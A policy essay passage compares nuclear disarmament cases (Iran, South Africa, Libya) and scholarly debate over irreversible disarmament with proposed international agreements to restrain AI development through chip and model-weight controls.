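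Estimates of how long the bombing set back Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's atomic energy commission for more than four decades, says in Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan* that the delay may be only another two or three years. He points out that Iran still has the people, the knowledge and most of the equipment. Unnamed experts in ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026) thought that Iran could produce a bomb in less than a year. The two estimates may be compatible, since rebuilding an industry takes longer than making one bomb from leftover material.

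Iran's surviving stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent matters most. If Iran could recover 42 kilograms of it and had one hidden group of 174 advanced centrifuges, it could in theory produce enough material for a bomb in about 25 days, though it would still have to build the weapon. Satellite images show construction at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. They cannot show what happens underground, though a retired American general in Hindustan Times' *Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites despite diplomacy* presents the construction as proof that Iran is rebuilding its programme.

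Iran's record supports part of each view. Iran chose when to begin its reversal on political grounds, waiting a year after the American withdrawal and then timing its breaches to put pressure on Europe. The physical steps it had already taken made the reversal slow enough to give other governments several years to respond, though they spent much of that time on talks that failed. If Iran had kept its large stock of enriched uranium in 2016, those governments would have had only weeks to respond after the same political collapse.

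### South Africa kept its uranium

South Africa built six bombs and most of a seventh while it was isolated over apartheid and fighting Soviet-backed forces in Angola. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled before the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and announced in 1993 that they had existed. Cliff and colleagues describe what happened to each part of the programme:

- Technicians melted the uranium parts into ingots, which the IAEA later placed under safeguards.
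- Officials destroyed most design documents and engineering drawings. A university professor audited the work, mostly by checking events at random.
- The government closed and dismantled its enrichment plants, and the new government led by the African National Congress later ended research into laser enrichment as uneconomic.
- Workers filled two deep test shafts in the Kalahari Desert with sand, scrap metal and concrete.
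- Special presses went to other industries, where inspectors checked on them from time to time.

South Africa kept the uranium. It has slowly used some of the ingots to make medical isotopes, and it declined American requests to give up the rest. A 2015 estimate put the remainder at about 220 kilograms, enough for about four of the old bombs, which used around 55 kilograms each.

South Africa could not erase what its weapons staff knew. Former staff had to find other jobs, and a few helped the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan develop centrifuges. Cliff and colleagues attribute part of the worry about leaked knowledge to poor records of how the small centrifuge programme ended, but they found no sign that any weapon designs leaked.

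There appears to be no authoritative estimate of how long South Africa would need to rearm. Work on its first enrichment plant began around 1971, and it had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb by about 1979. That suggests a rough upper limit of most of a decade if it started without material. With the ingots, engineers would mainly have to shape the metal and rebuild the other parts of a simple design. A year or two seems a reasonable guess for a determined government with access to experienced people, though most of the original team has retired or died.

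No South African government is known to have tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons. Cliff and colleagues give several reasons. The military threat from Angola and Mozambique had faded, and army leaders had never much wanted a weapon that was of little use against scattered troops in a desert. The country also needed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to escape sanctions, and a democracy replaced the secretive government that had built the bombs.

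South Africa thus fits the view that motives matter most, since it had the material and did not use it. But the government destroyed so much because it no longer wanted the weapons, so it is hard to separate the effect of the destruction from the effect of the change of mind. The same problem applies to Libya, which let the United States take away its centrifuges and weapon documents in 2004. Libya had no staff competent to evaluate the documents anyway. Iran's motive for having weapons outlasted the physical steps, but Iran never agreed to close its enrichment plants. The case for destroying chips remains untested by these programmes, because no country has accepted thorough destruction while still having strong reasons to rearm.

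### The dispute over irreversible disarmament

Researchers disagree about how to interpret cases like these. A 2011 study by Cliff and colleagues measures irreversibility by the cost and difficulty of rearming, on a five-level scale. Neither country moved up through the levels in order.

| Level | What the state does in addition | South Africa | Iran under the 2015 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dismantles warheads, stops making material for weapons | Yes | Had no warheads |
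| 2 | Destroys the warheads' cores | Yes, melted into ingots | Had none |
| 3 | Destroys all highly enriched uranium and plutonium, accepts monitoring of all nuclear sites | Monitoring only | Mostly |
| 4 | Eliminates enrichment and reprocessing plants | Yes | No |
| 5 | Eliminates all nuclear facilities, including reactors | No | No |

Cliff and colleagues point out that closing enrichment plants achieves little if a state still has enough material for its weapons. By that reasoning, South Africa remained fairly close to a bomb. Their scale measures how hard it would be to rearm, and they left the political and social reasons for rearming to a companion study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

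They do draw one practical lesson from politics, which is to take the steps that are hardest to reverse as early as possible. Suppose a state gives up its last weapon and a new leader wants it back a year later. If the state had planned to dispose of its material and plants after disarming, little of that work would be done, and the new leader could rearm quickly. If it had disposed of them years earlier, that option would be mostly gone. The staged approach to AI restraint does the opposite, leaving destruction until last.

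Nick Ritchie, a political scientist at the University of York, thinks the list of things to dismantle is too short. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), he describes a weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared ideas about what the weapons are for. In his account, the system lasts only as long as people keep funding it, training recruits, refurbishing sites and persuading politicians to support it. If they stop, it starts to decay and becomes steadily harder to rebuild.

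Ritchie separates a state's capacity to rearm from its intent, and argues that lasting disarmament has to reduce both, partly by changing what nuclear weapons mean to the society that had them. He borrows a distinction between total irreversibility, which he accepts is unattainable, and adequate irreversibility, which states can increase by degrees. His account explains the South African case well, because there the institutions and the ideas behind the bomb disappeared together. It offers governments less help with the first few years after dismantlement, when most of the skills remain.

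Mayhew and colleagues, at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, are more concerned with what governments would accept. The measures that would give the most confidence are the least feasible because they cost the most and require the most intrusive inspections. The researchers regard disarmament as a process that states must maintain long after the last weapon is gone. It needs verification, the will to act if someone starts to rearm, and an international environment in which nobody wants the weapons back, which they call perhaps the most difficult part. Iran's case supports this view, since inspectors reported the breaches promptly but governments could not agree on a response that worked.

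Christopher Ford, who ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau during Trump's first term, rejects irreversibility as a goal. In *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024), he calls strict irreversibility a fiction, since anyone who has built the bomb once could build it again more easily. He also thinks a state facing a threat to its existence might be foolish to give up that option.

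Ford's best evidence comes from the 1990s. The United States took thousands of warheads out of service after the Cold War but kept some intact in reserve. He argues that without this reserve Washington would have cut its deployed arsenal more slowly and perhaps stopped sooner. If he is right, reversible steps can lead to more disarmament because governments are more willing to take them. He adds that the United States later let its warhead factories shrink too far, and that this probably encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals. The claim about Russia and China is conjecture, because both countries had other reasons to expand.

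Keeping every state ready to rearm could make disarmament less stable. A US National Academy of Sciences report, cited by Cliff and colleagues, warns that permitted weapons work would make cheating easier to hide, and that states poised to rearm might rush to do so in a crisis. Ford himself doubts that a world of disarmed but prepared states would be stable.

Ford agrees with Ritchie and the Vienna researchers that politics comes first. Argentina and Brazil gave up their early weapons programmes after military rule ended, and South Africa disarmed as apartheid was collapsing. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan handed over Soviet warheads that they could not have maintained or used effectively, in return for security assurances. Ford concedes that Ukraine may now have mixed feelings. Russia's invasion has made such assurances less persuasive to any state considering disarmament, whatever happens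 to the hardware.

No one in this debate claims that destroying a weapons programme is enough to keep a state disarmed, or denies that it makes rearming slower. They disagree about whether the extra time is worth what a state gives up to get it, which depends on how likely the political bargain is to fail. The bargain behind the Iranian deal failed in less than three years.

### What carries over to AI

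South Africa's army was glad to be rid of its bombs, and its government had more to gain by giving them up than by keeping them. By contrast, the leading AI developers' models earn billions of dollars, so customers, employees and investors would press for work to resume, as would governments that see AI as a military advantage. Ritchie's four elements would also be harder to dismantle in AI, because universities and thousands of ordinary companies sustain the skills and enthusiasm.

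Iran is a closer match. It insisted on enriching uranium for civilian purposes, so the 2015 nuclear deal had to leave it more than 5,000 working centrifuges. An AI agreement that lets companies keep chips to serve customers makes the same concession, and those chips can be switched to the prohibited use in a day. The deal compensated by keeping Iran's stock of enriched uranium small. The nearest equivalents in AI are the weights of strong models, which also give a developer a head start, and the September 2026 proposal would delete the strongest of them.

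Model weights are much harder to account for than uranium, however. All the uranium that enters a plant must come out as product or waste. The IAEA relied on this in South Africa, where production records matched the number of bombs the government had declared, even though the bombs were gone and many documents had been destroyed. The theft of 42 kilograms of uranium would leave a gap in such records, but copying a model would not.

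Technical progress would also erode AI restraint faster than it erodes nuclear disarmament. A bomb needs about as much uranium today as it did when South Africa gave up its bombs, so a state that has lost its material faces nearly the same task thirty years later. Centrifuges do improve, but Iran took well over a decade to get from its oldest models to its newest, which were about five times as productive. AI methods that improve threefold a year would improve fivefold in about eighteen months. Iran's permitted tests of advanced centrifuges let it come back with better machines than it had given up, which is a warning for AI restraint.

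In other respects chips are easier to control than uranium. Iran mines some of its own uranium and makes its own centrifuges. The Khan network supplied Libya with centrifuge parts from companies in Malaysia, Turkey, South Korea, Japan and several other countries, according to Cliff and colleagues. No smuggler could assemble a modern chip factory that way. New AI chips depend largely on ASML and TSMC, so a few governments could stop the supply.

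Hidden chips are also easier to detect than hidden uranium. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent would fit on a truck, needs no electricity and will keep for millions of years. A party with 16,000 hidden H100-equivalents would have to run them for about two years to repeat the baseline run, drawing around 20 megawatts the whole time. Some of the chips would fail, and the party would have no legal source of replacements. Inspectors who lost track of the chips would have much longer to find them than the 25 days Iran might need for its last step.

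Chips are also quicker to destroy than warheads. Dismantling one nuclear warhead can take weeks, and disposing of its plutonium can take decades, so political support may fade before the work is finished. Cliff and colleagues describe a faster method once proposed by Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy scholar at Harvard. Workers would push steel wire through the narrow tube into a warhead's hollow core until the core could no longer be compressed, which could make thousands of warheads useless within weeks. Chips are simpler to destroy because they are not radioactive and inspectors can watch without learning how to build a weapon. A government could shred the baseline cluster in days, so a short period of political agreement would be enough, as it rarely has been for disposing of plutonium.

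The bombing of Iran is relevant to proposals to enforce an AI agreement by attacking data centres, because it destroyed equipment but also gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out. Iran's ambassador told the IAEA's board in November that his country would not accept being bombed while others demanded details of its materials and sites, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. A government whose data centres had been attacked could take the same position, and it would have less material to hide than Iran does, since the weights of its best model would fit on a few drives. The attackers might delay its AI programme by a year or more without knowing afterwards how much of the delay remained.
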